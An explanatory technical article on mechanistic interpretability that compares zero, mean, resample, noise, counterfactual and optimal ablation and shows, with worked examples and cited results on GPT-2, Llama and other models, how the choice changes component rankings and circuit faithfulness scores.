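An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* argues against zero and mean ablation because both can produce off-distribution activations, which affect measured performance unpredictably. Suppose a model estimates some quantity, and replacing a component's activation with its mean happens to push the estimates up. Even if the component is irrelevant, mean ablation will make it look useful on data where the model usually guesses too high, and will improve the model's accuracy on data where it usually guesses too low.

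The appendix also objects that replacing an activation with a constant removes variation the network may depend on. Its example is a network trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The network normally uses modules 1 and 2, but if module 2 is off, it uses module 3 and does almost as well. Zeroing module 2 makes the network switch to module 3, so module 2 looks unimportant. Resampling instead gives module 2 a normal-looking output from the wrong input, so the network doesn't switch and performance drops. Redwood Research admits that the example is somewhat unrealistic. The example still shows that resampling can detect a dependence that zero ablation misses, although part of the drop comes from the misleading output that resampling inserts.

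Resampling only tries activations that occur in D, so it can't show how the network would respond to others. A later Alignment Forum post, *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, reports that the method can fail to reject a false hypothesis because effects cancel, when the structure of the task prevents resampling from distinguishing two explanations. For example, if two rules give the same answer on every input in the dataset, exchanging activations among those inputs won't show which rule the network follows.

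### Noise and paired prompts

Kevin Meng and colleagues made Gaussian noise popular in 2022 with causal tracing, a method for locating where a language model stores facts. They added noise to a prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the start of the forward pass, to disrupt the model's answer. They then restored clean activations to find which ones brought the answer back. This method doesn't require a second prompt, but the researcher still has to choose the amount of noise. Redwood Research objects that noise takes the model off-distribution, and that noise of a fixed size may have no effect on a much larger activation. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the method has fallen out of use, partly because the corruption sometimes fails. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still answer correctly.

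Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend paired prompts, because a pair lets a researcher change one detail and hold the rest fixed. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that process which person is named, but not those that represent the fact that the answer should be a country. They add that paired prompts tend to take the model less far off-distribution than zero or mean ablation does.

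Finding the pairs is difficult. Li and Janson point out that the method works best on prompts that match token for token in all but a few positions. Researchers can write such prompts for simple tasks like IOI, but for some behaviours there may be no suitable partner prompt. Even when there is one, researchers have to decide which details to change for each new task.

### An example with two components

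The choice of replacement can reverse the importance ranking of components, even in an example with only two. Component 1 outputs 4 or 6 equally often, and the later layers turn its output h into (h − 5)². Component 2 outputs −1 or +1 equally often, and the later layers multiply its output by 5. Each component's importance is its mean absolute error, the average size of the change in the final value when a researcher replaces the component's activation.

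| | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Component 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For component 1, the final value is always 1, because 4 and 6 are equally far from 5. Zero ablation changes it to 25, an error of 24. Mean ablation inserts 5 and changes it to 0, an error of 1. Resampling inserts 4 or 6, which leaves the final value at 1.

For component 2, the final value is −5 or +5. The mean is zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation both change the final value to 0, an error of 5. Resampling leaves the final value correct half the time and off by 10 the other half, so its average error is also 5.

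Zero ablation makes component 1 look almost five times as important as component 2, while the other two methods put component 2 first. For someone tracing where information flows, 0 is a sensible score for component 1, because its variation never affects the result. Zero ablation's score of 24 is useful to someone planning to delete the component. It is harder to find a use for mean ablation's score of 1, because the error comes entirely from inserting the mean, 5, which component 1 never takes. Yet 5 is the best constant guess in Li and Janson's sense. Its average squared distance from the true activation is 1, compared with 2 for a constant guess of 4.

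Whether the ablations agree on component 2 depends on how error is measured. With squared error, component 2 scores 25 under zero and mean ablation but 50 under resampling. Whenever the later layers are linear, resampling gives exactly twice the average squared error of mean ablation, because the replacement varies as much as the original. A higher score under resampling therefore does not necessarily mean that the component carries more information.

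The scores from the other two replacements depend on the choice of counterfactual partner and the size of the noise. If a counterfactual partner always switches each component to its other value, the scores are 0 for component 1 and 10 for component 2. If the partner leaves both values unchanged, both scores are 0. Noise that adds or subtracts 1 at random gives scores of 2 and 5, and noise a tenth as large gives 0.2 and 0.5.

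### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson call an ablation total when the replacement is statistically independent of the current input x, as in zero, mean and resample ablation. In partial ablation, the replacement may depend on x. Gaussian noise is partial because it is added to the original value, and counterfactual patching is partial because the input paired with x resembles it.

After counterfactual patching, a low score may mean only that the component contributes something both prompts share, such as the signal that the answer is a country. Li and Janson regard this as a weakness if the aim is to measure everything a component contributes. But it is why a researcher who only wants to know where the model handles the person's name would use paired prompts.

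Wang and colleagues averaged activations within templates, so their replacement value depends on the current sentence's template. Strictly, that makes it a partial ablation, although the information it leaves in place is the grammar they meant to keep. Causal scrubbing can include both total and partial ablations. Swaps of component C are total because the replacement can come from any input, while swaps of component A are partial because the first number must be above 3 in both inputs or in neither.

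Replacement values that don't depend on the input can still give a component different scores, such as the 24, 1 and 0 for component 1. Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

### Matching ablations to input baselines

Li and Janson show in a literature review that researchers used most of these replacements on inputs before applying them to internal components. The ablations pair naturally with input baselines as follows.

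| Inside the network | Closest input baseline | Depends on the current input? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | All-zero input, often a black image | No |
| Mean ablation | Mean image, or the average value of each feature | No |
| Resample ablation | Values sampled from the training data | No |
| Gaussian noise | Noise centred on the input | Yes |
| Counterfactual patching | An altered version of the same input, such as a generated healthy scan | Yes |
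| No exact match | Blurred image | Yes |

Mathematically, zero ablation does to an activation exactly what a zero baseline does to an input feature. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) writes removal by zeros as f(x_S, 0), where x_S stands for the features that remain. An all-zero input can be a black image, but many image classifiers first subtract the average colour of the training images from every pixel, and for them it is a uniform grey.

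Resampling also has a close counterpart in KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, which draws the missing features from the data without regard to the ones that remain. KernelSHAP averages the network's outputs over many draws before making any comparison, whereas Li and Janson compute the loss for each draw and then average the losses. For component 2, the resampled outputs average 0, so averaging them first gives a squared error of 25, the same as mean ablation. Averaging the squared errors instead gives 50, so two researchers who both report sampling from the data could get results that differ by a factor of two.

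Blurring and mean ablation both take averages, but mean ablation averages one component over many inputs, while blurring averages neighbouring pixels within a single image. The result of blurring therefore depends on that image. Suppose a dark photograph has pixels 0.1 and 0.3, and a bright one has pixels 0.7 and 0.9. The mean image is (0.4, 0.6) for both, so you can't tell from it which photograph it replaces. Complete blurring gives (0.2, 0.2) for the first and (0.8, 0.8) for the second, so you can still tell which was dark. In Li and Janson's terms, blurring is a partial ablation and replacing a photograph with the mean image is a total one.

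Blurring has more in common with adding noise. With both, the researcher sets how much of the original survives, and fine detail disappears before the broad layout. Blurring also resembles counterfactual patching, since it produces a version of the same input without one kind of content. Unlike noise, though, blurring isn't random, and a heavily blurred photograph is an unusual image, whereas a counterfactual prompt is an ordinary sentence.

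*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes two noise baselines. One draws each pixel uniformly from the allowed range, ignoring the image, and the other draws each pixel from a normal distribution centred on the pixel's original value. The uniform baseline is a total ablation, and the centred one is partial. Because pixels must stay between black and white, the centred baseline turns into the uniform one as the noise grows. Activations usually have no such limits, so adding more noise makes them larger and more abnormal.

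For activations from another input, the connection with attribution goes further than resemblance. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply integrated gradients to a vector inside the network. The baseline is usually zero, but they set it to the activation h′ that the component produces on a second input. Completeness then gives

output with h′ patched in = original output − sum of the attributions

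Component 1 has an activation of 4. With a baseline of 6, the gradient averages zero along the line between the two values, so the attribution is 0 and patching doesn't change the output. With a baseline of 0, the attribution is −24, so patching raises the output from 1 to 1 + 24 = 25. These match the earlier results from resampling and zero ablation, respectively. Running the patch directly takes less computing than the integral, so the equation is useful mainly for showing that choosing a baseline for attribution is the same as choosing a replacement activation for patching.

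Park and colleagues in effect choose a baseline twice. They rank the connections in a model by integrated gradients, with activations from a contrasting text as the baseline, and then test the heads they find by setting them to zero. The ranking is based on what differs between the two texts, but setting the heads to zero removes everything they contribute, including whatever the texts share.

Some methods for removing input features have no useful counterpart inside a network. A generative model can fill a gap in a photograph to suit the surroundings, often in many plausible ways. Li and Janson note, however, that the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine a neuron's value. A replacement consistent with all of them would be nearly identical to the original, so the ablation would remove almost nothing.

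Picard and colleagues want an image baseline that depends on the network but not on the input image, which amounts to a total ablation of the input. Their approach is also related to zero ablation, because they search for an image that sets the activations near the end of the network to zero. They treat zero there as the absence of features, an assumption Wang and colleagues questioned for attention heads.

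Zero means different things in the two settings. A black pixel has a visible meaning, and a classifier has learned how to respond to it from photographs of whales and night skies. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a zero activation has no special meaning, and component 1 shows how arbitrary it can be. Suppose we rewrite the network so that component 1 outputs −1 or +1 instead of 4 or 6, and the later layers compute h² instead of (h − 5)². The final value stays the same for every input, but the error from zero ablation falls from 24 to 1, while the errors from mean and resample ablation stay at 1 and 0.

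When a network is trained with dropout, its later layers receive zeros in place of missing components and learn to treat zero as a sign that no information is available. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation accurately measures lost information in such a network, but they don't recommend using dropout for this purpose. Dropout encourages several components to do the same work, which makes it harder to tell what any one of them does.

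Realistic replacements are much easier to obtain for activations inside a network than for its inputs. Producing a plausible healthy version of a patient's X-ray requires a generative model and a check that the model changed only the disease. A researcher can get a normal activation by running the network on another prompt and storing the result. The words in the two prompts still have to line up, because an activation from a verb's position is a poor substitute for one from a name's position.

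## How much does the choice change which components look important?

In the two-component example, a different replacement value reversed the ranking. Several groups have measured how much the choice matters in real language models, and the results depend on what they tested. Researchers rank components by replacing them one at a time and comparing the effects. They test whether a circuit is necessary by replacing all of it and checking whether the behaviour breaks. They test whether it is sufficient by keeping the circuit, replacing everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. The sufficiency score is usually called faithfulness.

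When researchers switched replacements, necessity results mostly held up, but faithfulness scores often changed. Rankings of single components can also change a great deal, though there is little recent evidence on this.

### Ranking single components

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting the prompt in activation patching. One adds Gaussian noise to the key tokens, as in causal tracing, and the other swaps those tokens for others, as in the prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For factual recall, they wrote 145 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers. They tested these on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0%. The right answer's logit was on average 6.85 higher than that of the paired wrong answer, a gap that makes the right answer about 940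 times as probable.

Zhang and Nanda found that adding noise to the token embeddings and replacing tokens could give quite different results for which components mattered. On factual recall, noise made the middle MLP layers look much more important than token replacement did. They set the noise to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, as Meng and colleagues had done. A noisy prompt has no natural wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda scored both methods using the wrong answer from the paired prompt used for token replacement.

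Part of the difference probably comes from what information each method leaves in the corrupted run. After token replacement, only components that distinguish the two landmarks get credit. Heavy noise can also destroy the information that the subject is a landmark, so any component that restores it gets some credit. Because noise may also push the model off-distribution, Zhang and Nanda recommended token replacement.

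A year after that recommendation, Li and Janson still saw no consensus on how to ablate a component. Their scores for the IOI task differ several-fold between zero, mean and resample ablation.

In a small experiment from 2026, two ways of replacing one attention head's output gave completely different results. A hobbyist trained a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. One feature was active mainly when a word or phrase was repeated shortly after its first appearance. The hobbyist built 2,000 test sequences in which a token A comes just before a token B and appears again after a short gap, replaced the output of one layer-12 head at a time, and measured the change in the feature's activation.

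| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Head 3 seems to drive the feature under zero ablation, but it doesn't support the feature at all under mean ablation. Head 2, which had no effect under zero ablation, has the largest effect under mean ablation. The hobbyist had already drafted a write-up of head 3 as a one-head circuit before trying mean ablation.

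The hobbyist blamed zero ablation, because a head's output is never exactly zero in training. Another possible explanation is that the averages came from the same test sequences, all of which contain a repeat. If head 3 signals "this token has occurred before" on all of them, its average output may still carry that signal, and mean ablation would leave it in place. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in the IOI task by averaging over prompts with three unrelated names. Averaging over sequences without repeats would help distinguish the two explanations.

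However, in the same experiment, a second feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, fell by about 30% under both methods when the hobbyist ablated head 6. The experiment covered only one layer of one model, and the effect sizes come from a single run, so we can't tell from it how common such reversals are.

### Testing whether a circuit is necessary

When a group of components has a large effect, the effect usually appears under both zero and mean ablation. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both methods on five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing the heads lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6%, and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3%. On plain arithmetic the drops were 60.2% and 55.4%, while a general measure of ability fell by 1.0% under both. The differences between the two methods are no bigger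 than the variation between random samples of the test questions. Zeroing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by only about 6% and had no clear effect on arithmetic. The conclusion that these five heads are special for mathematics therefore doesn't depend on the choice between zero and mean ablation.

Li and Subramani (2026) made a much broader check in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, covering six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each of 1,000 inputs per task, they scored every component and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept on at least half of the inputs. They built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and separately from individual MLP neurons.

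They also used two scoring methods, both variants of attribution patching. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) uses an averaged gradient, and RelP (relevance patching) uses a modified one.

Their necessity score compares the circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks:

necessity = (accuracy with the random set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

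If a model scores 100% normally, 90% without the random set and 34% without the circuit, the circuit's necessity is 0.56. The paper also measures a specificity gap, which is the accuracy the model loses on a task when that task's own circuit is ablated, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is ablated. A gap near zero means the circuit matters about as much to its own task as other tasks' circuits do.

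Li and Subramani ran these tests with zero ablation and then repeated them with mean ablation, which replaces each component's activation with its average over altered prompts for the task. The table gives averages over all models and tasks, with the specificity gap in percentage points.

| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
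| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The paper's main conclusion is that circuits of heads and MLP blocks matter for a task but aren't specific to it, whereas neuron circuits are. This conclusion holds under both ablations. The accuracy drops under the two ablations are also closely correlated, at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.80 to 0.86 for neurons.

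The method for finding the circuit mattered much more than the method for ablating it. With heads and MLP blocks, necessity was 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits and 0.11 for RelP circuits under the same zero ablation. For a given task, the two methods' circuits shared only 23% of their combined components, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

Smaller differences are less stable. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B, the necessity of the RelP neuron circuits was 0.49 under zero ablation and 0.36 under mean ablation. For EAP-IG neuron circuits, the five models rank in the same order of specificity under both ablations, but the gap between first and last shrinks from 23.6 points to 11.9. We can safely conclude from these data that Qwen3-4B has the most specific neuron circuits of the five, but not by how much.

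We should also expect agreement from this design, because removing any set of components does some general damage to a model, and subtracting the random set's effect cancels part of it. Li and Subramani also kept the same circuits throughout and changed only the ablation used to test them, so their results don't show that a search based on zero ablation would find the same circuit as one based on mean ablation. They didn't repeat the experiments with resample ablation.

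Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, did include resampling. The paper studies a new model with the design of GPT-2 small and treats single units of the MLP layers and single channels of the attention heads as components, about 46,000 in total. For each prediction, Oskin's method picks out a small set of components that contribute to it. Replacing that set with zeros changed the predicted token 81% of the time, compared with 74% for means and 75% for resampled values. Oskin puts the sampling error on such percentages at around 8 points for 150 predictions, so the seven-point spread is hardly distinguishable from no difference.

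### When two groups of heads look alike

Mean ablation is less useful for separating groups with effects of similar size, at least in Park and colleagues' experience. Their zero-ablation study of reasoning heads also covered heads from the circuit of the base model, the version before reasoning training. On AMC problems, another set from American mathematics competitions, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 66.2% to 59.0%, while zeroing the base-model heads lowered it to 53.0%.

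Park and colleagues then tried mean ablation in a pilot on the same model, with five heads from each group. Ablating either group lowered the AMC score from about 60% to about 50%. They concluded that their mean ablation distinguished only weakly between groups of heads, and used zero ablation for the main experiments. They attribute the weak result to the reference distribution. IOI prompts share templates, but open-ended mathematics prompts differ in length and content, and the same token position may fall in the middle of a calculation in one solution and at the final answer in another. An average over such a mixture may not represent any particular stage of a solution.

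That could be right, but equal drops would also be expected if the two groups were about equally important. The zero-ablation results don't provide a consistent ranking for comparison, since the reasoning heads mattered more on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, while the base-model heads mattered more on AMC and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The pilot therefore can't show which method is at fault. Park and colleagues interpret a large drop under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely, which is a narrower claim than saying that the heads carry out the reasoning.

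### When agreement between zero and mean is automatic

When a component's average activation is close to zero, zero and mean ablation insert almost the same value, so they give similar results. Their agreement is then little evidence that the component would look equally important under other ablation methods.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation using BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. For each grammatical phenomenon, the study used 500 pairs to find the 1% of units most involved. It then ablated those units with each method and measured how much less often the model preferred the grammatical sentence on another 500 pairs.

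| Model | Correlation between zero and mean results |
|---|---|
| Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek, Mistral | 0.988–0.999 |
| Gemma | 0.766 |
| GPT-2 | 0.541 |

In the first five models, the average activations were around 0.0001 or smaller, so a correlation near 1 is expected. In GPT-2, many averages were clearly different from zero, so zero and mean ablation may disagree more there than in many newer models. This matters for the older literature, much of which studies GPT-2. It also means that a researcher who repeats a zero-ablation experiment with mean ablation in Llama or Mistral, and gets the same result, may have learned very little. Reporting how far the averages are from zero, relative to the activations' usual variation, would let readers judge whether the two tests really differed.

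Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the selected units are special. Mean ablation of those units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop had little to do with which units the study selected.

### Testing whether a circuit is sufficient

Researchers knew by 2024 that faithfulness scores were fragile. Miller and colleagues reviewed seven studies of circuits and related mechanisms and found that no two had used exactly the same procedure. They then varied the test on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small while keeping the circuit fixed.

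Wang and colleagues had originally kept the circuit's heads at the token positions where each one was supposed to act, and mean-ablated the rest. The score is a percentage of the full model's logit difference:

faithfulness = 100 × logit difference with only the circuit intact / logit difference of the full model

The circuit scored 87%. A score below 0% would mean that the circuit favors the wrong name, and a score above 100% would mean that it favors the right name more strongly than the full model does.

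The most important thing Miller and colleagues varied was what counts as a part of the circuit. Node ablation replaces a head's output for every later component, while edge ablation replaces it for only one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads.

| Change to the IOI test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
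| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the mean | Higher |
| Use only prompts where the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

With edge ablation at specific token positions, the median score was well over 100%. This is awkward because that version of the test most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed. A score above 100% means that the ablation removed something outside the circuit that normally suppresses the right answer. The effect of resampling was statistically clear for whole heads but not for edges.

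In the last row of the table, only the averaging method changes, and the network stays the same. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Both are reasonable summaries of the same four numbers, but the first suggests that the circuit is slightly incomplete and the second that it overshoots the full model.

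A circuit's average score can also hide failures on individual prompts, because scores that are too high can offset scores that are too low. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores get this extreme when the full model gives the two names nearly equal probability, because the formula then divides by a number near zero.

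They found similar problems in a circuit for completing Python documentation in a small attention-only model. When they ablated edges, the circuit performed significantly better with mean values than with resampled ones. The circuit's discoverers had resampled whole heads, and someone who resampled edges instead would have trusted the circuit less than they did.

The largest gap came from a proposed circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays. Miller and colleagues tested it in the open model Pythia 2.8B, with football, baseball and basketball as the possible answers. When they mean-ablated the whole model, accuracy was about 33%, the same as random guessing. When they resampled instead, accuracy was 0%, both for the fully ablated model and for the one with the circuit intact.

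A model with no information about the athlete should be right a third of the time, so a score of 0% doesn't show that nothing was left of the mechanism. To be wrong every time, the model needs information that points to a wrong answer. The replacement prompts supplied this because their athlete always played a different sport. Resampling therefore tested whether the circuit could outweigh the activations from the other prompt. The original study set out to find where the model looks up the fact and never presented the mechanism as a complete circuit, so neither score refutes the study.

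Miller and colleagues concluded that a faithfulness score depends on both the circuit and how it is tested. They also showed, in a tiny artificial transformer, that even which circuit is correct can depend on the choice of ablation.

### Why zero ablation can flatter a circuit

Oskin put the same components through a necessity test and a sufficiency test with all three common replacements.

| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
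|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity: the prediction changes when the circuit is replaced | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Sufficiency: the prediction survives when everything else is replaced | 33% | 5% | 3% |

Someone who replaces activations with zeros might conclude that the circuit can produce a third of the predictions on its own, but with means or resampled values, it can produce almost none. The choice changes the necessity scores for the same components by only seven points.

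The necessity test replaces a small set of components and leaves the others to work as usual, while the sufficiency test replaces nearly all of the model's 46,000 components at once. In the sufficiency test, the average effects of the replacements can therefore add up to a large total.

Each component raises or lowers the predicted token's logit, and most of these effects cancel. In Oskin's model, the reductions add up to about twenty times the net total. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes these reductions, so the predicted token's logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

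A simple example shows how the scores come apart. Suppose the right token leads its nearest rival by 1, made up of three contributions:

- The circuit adds 3, all of it specific to this input.
- Components outside the circuit subtract 4 on every input.
- Other components outside the circuit add 2, also specific to this input.

If everything outside the circuit is replaced with zeros, the lead is 3, three times its normal value, and the prediction holds. If it is replaced with means, the input-specific 2 disappears but the constant −4 stays, so the lead is 3 − 4 = −1 and the prediction fails. Resampling also keeps the −4, but replaces the 2 with the input-specific contribution from another input, which may favour the rival.

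The necessity test replaces the circuit itself. The circuit's contribution of 3 is specific to this input and averages zero over all inputs, so zero and mean ablation both reduce the lead to 1 − 3 = −2. The two methods therefore give the same result here, although they disagree completely in the sufficiency test.

In this example, neither sufficiency result is a fair summary. When the usual opposition is present, the circuit can't produce the prediction without the outside contribution of 2. Zero ablation hides this need because it removes the opposition along with the outside contribution. Mean ablation reveals it, but a sufficiency score of zero would hide that the circuit supplies more of the input-specific support than everything else combined.

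The best-known figure in Oskin's paper also comes from zero ablation. A separate search found that as few as eight components can produce a prediction when zeros replace every other component at that position in the text. Eight random components failed on all 115 predictions, so zeroing doesn't make just any set look sufficient. But zeroing also removes the components that push against the prediction, and more than eight may be needed when those are present.

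The same problem appears in work on adapting language models to languages with little training data. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tests sets of attention heads mainly with mean ablation and repeats the tests with zeros. The sufficiency scores varied more with zeros. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a comparison set labelled "Near-zero" kept much of the model's accuracy when zeros replaced all the other heads. A necessity test exposed the problem, because removing that set did far less damage than removing the proposed circuit. According to the paper, a set can score well on a sufficiency test because the network has spare copies of what it needs, or because the zeros have disabled heads that normally interfere.

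### Comparing methods for finding circuits

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) suggests that the choice of ablation can change how attribution methods compare, as well as their scores, even when every method faces the same test. The paper tests each method's ranking of a model's parts by keeping the highest-ranked parts and replacing the rest, first with activations from a second prompt and then with zeros. Several gradient-based methods that did well with the second prompt's activations did much worse with zeros. The paper's own method did well in both tests, but it learns its ranking from ablations, and the researchers had retrained it with zeros for the second test.

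This resembles the result for image heatmaps, where each heatmap did best when the test filled in removed pixels with the same baseline the heatmap used. We have no reason to expect a ranking that estimates the effect of replacing activations with those from a second prompt to predict the effect of replacing them with zeros. A benchmark that uses only one replacement therefore partly rewards methods for using the same one.

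The choice of ablation even changed the lowest possible score. On some tasks, accuracy could fall to 0 when the replacement values came from a second prompt, but only to about 0.5 when they were zeros. Presumably the second prompt pushes the model towards the opposite answer, as it did with the athletes, while zeros leave it to guess between two options. *Matryoshka attribution* rescales the zero-ablation score so that guessing counts as 0, which prevents a method that found nothing from scoring about 0.5.

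## How much of the damage comes from lost information?

In the test on athletes and their sports, resampling pushed accuracy below random guessing because the replacement activations pointed to the wrong sport. An ablation can therefore cause damage by adding misleading information as well as by removing useful information.

Li and Janson call the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the damage from losing the original activation's information about the input. Spoofing is the damage from false or contradictory information that the replacement inserts. The replacement may lead the network to treat the input as a different one, as happened with the athletes. It may also contradict information about the real input that other components still carry. Later activations can then take values that never occurred in training, and the network may handle them badly.

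In the simplest example, a classifier has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. Normally it gives the right label a probability of 1. If the component's information were removed, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of 0.5, and the KL divergence from the original output would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher inserts the component's activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite. The component produces that activation whenever the classifier receives the other input, so spoofing (giving the model misleading information) does not require an off-distribution value.

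### The constant that does the least damage

Zero, mean and resample ablation all remove everything a component carries about the current input, so their deletion effect is the same. If one of them does more damage than another, lost information can't explain the difference. Li and Janson conclude that the right replacement for measuring importance is the one that does the least damage. Optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant

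a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with a inserted, original output) over D

Here D is the set of inputs for the task under study, and L is usually the KL divergence. A replacement's loss gap is the average of L under that replacement. The intact model has a gap of zero.

No total ablation has a smaller gap than replacing the activation with a*. Let g(a) be the average loss over D when the same constant a replaces the activation on every input. Zero ablation has the gap g(0), and mean ablation has the gap g(μ). Resample ablation draws a at random, independently of the input, so its gap is the average of g(a) over the draws. Since g(a*) is the lowest value of g, no average of its values can be lower. This proof holds only for replacements that are independent of the input. A partial ablation can have a smaller gap, and restoring the original activation reduces the gap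 to zero.

In the earlier two-component example, replacing component 1 with a constant of 4 gives an error of 0, compared with 1 when it is replaced with the mean and 24 when it is replaced with zero.

In a real network no exact formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on shrinking networks, derives an approximation that shows how the result differs from the mean. It treats each input's loss as a parabola near the actual activation, which gives

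a* ≈ curvature-weighted mean − average slope / average curvature

The curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the activation moves away from its real value. Suppose a component outputs 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half, and the curvature is three times as high on the second half. The curvature-weighted mean is then 7.5, while the ordinary mean is 5. Using the weighted mean as the constant puts it closer to the activations where a change of a given size raises the loss most.

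The slope term matters only for some losses. Li and Janson compare the ablated model's output with the original output, so the loss is at its minimum when the activation is unchanged, and the slope is zero. A loss measured against the correct answers may have a nonzero slope there. The constant can then correct some of the model's systematic errors, and the ablated model may even have a lower loss than the intact one.

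When another total ablation method produces a larger gap than optimal ablation, Li and Janson attribute all of the difference to spoofing. They accept that the optimal gap may also include some spoofing, because if a component always sends a strong and exact signal, there may be no value that later layers would treat as missing information.

### Results on indirect object identification

Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For counterfactual patching they replaced the names in each prompt with random distinct ones.

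| Ablation | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over altered prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, they attribute to spoofing about 89% of the zero-ablation gap, 82% of the resampling gap and 67% of the mean-ablation gap. Even with mean ablation, the best of the three standard methods on this measure, most of the measured damage does not come from lost information.

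The last column compares how each method ranks the components, regardless of the size of their scores, with how counterfactual patching ranks them. Li and Janson use counterfactual patching as the reference because the paired prompts share most of their words, so the replacement seldom contradicts the rest of the sentence. Optimal ablation gives the most similar ranking and zero ablation the least similar. However, counterfactual patching doesn't measure a component's true importance, because it leaves in place whatever the two prompts share.

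The median also understates how much counterfactual patching and optimal ablation differ. For the median component, the optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap. For some components, counterfactual patching must therefore do far more damage than optimal ablation. Spoofing could explain this, because a head that copies names to the output does a lot of harm when it copies the wrong name.

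### Results on circuits

To find circuits, Li and Janson treated GPT-2 small as a graph with 32,491 connections, searched for the best small subset to keep, and ablated the rest. When they kept 1,000 connections on the IOI task, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual patching, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

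In their conference slides, Li and Janson compare optimal ablation with counterfactual patching, which removes less information but does more damage. If only deletion mattered, counterfactual patching should do less damage, so they conclude that most of the damage comes from spoofing. This is good evidence that spoofing occurs, but the size of the difference also reflects fitting, because optimal ablation's constants are adjusted to suit the circuit and the counterfactual activations are not.

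Comparing resampling across tasks supports the same explanation. Li and Janson also used the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. These prompts all follow one template, so a resampled activation comes from the same kind of word as the one it replaces. IOI prompts follow several templates, so resampling can replace a name's activation with a verb's. The table gives the loss on both tasks for small circuits and for random circuits of similar size.

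| Ablation outside the circuit | IOI, best circuit found | IOI, random circuits | Greater-Than, best circuit found | Greater-Than, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.264 | 4.529 | 0.033 | 1.010 |
| Resample | 1.779 | 6.527 | 0.056 | 2.109 |
| Optimal | 0.176 | 2.723 | 0.029 | 0.900 |
| Counterfactual | 0.191 | 4.264 | 0.021 | 1.785 |

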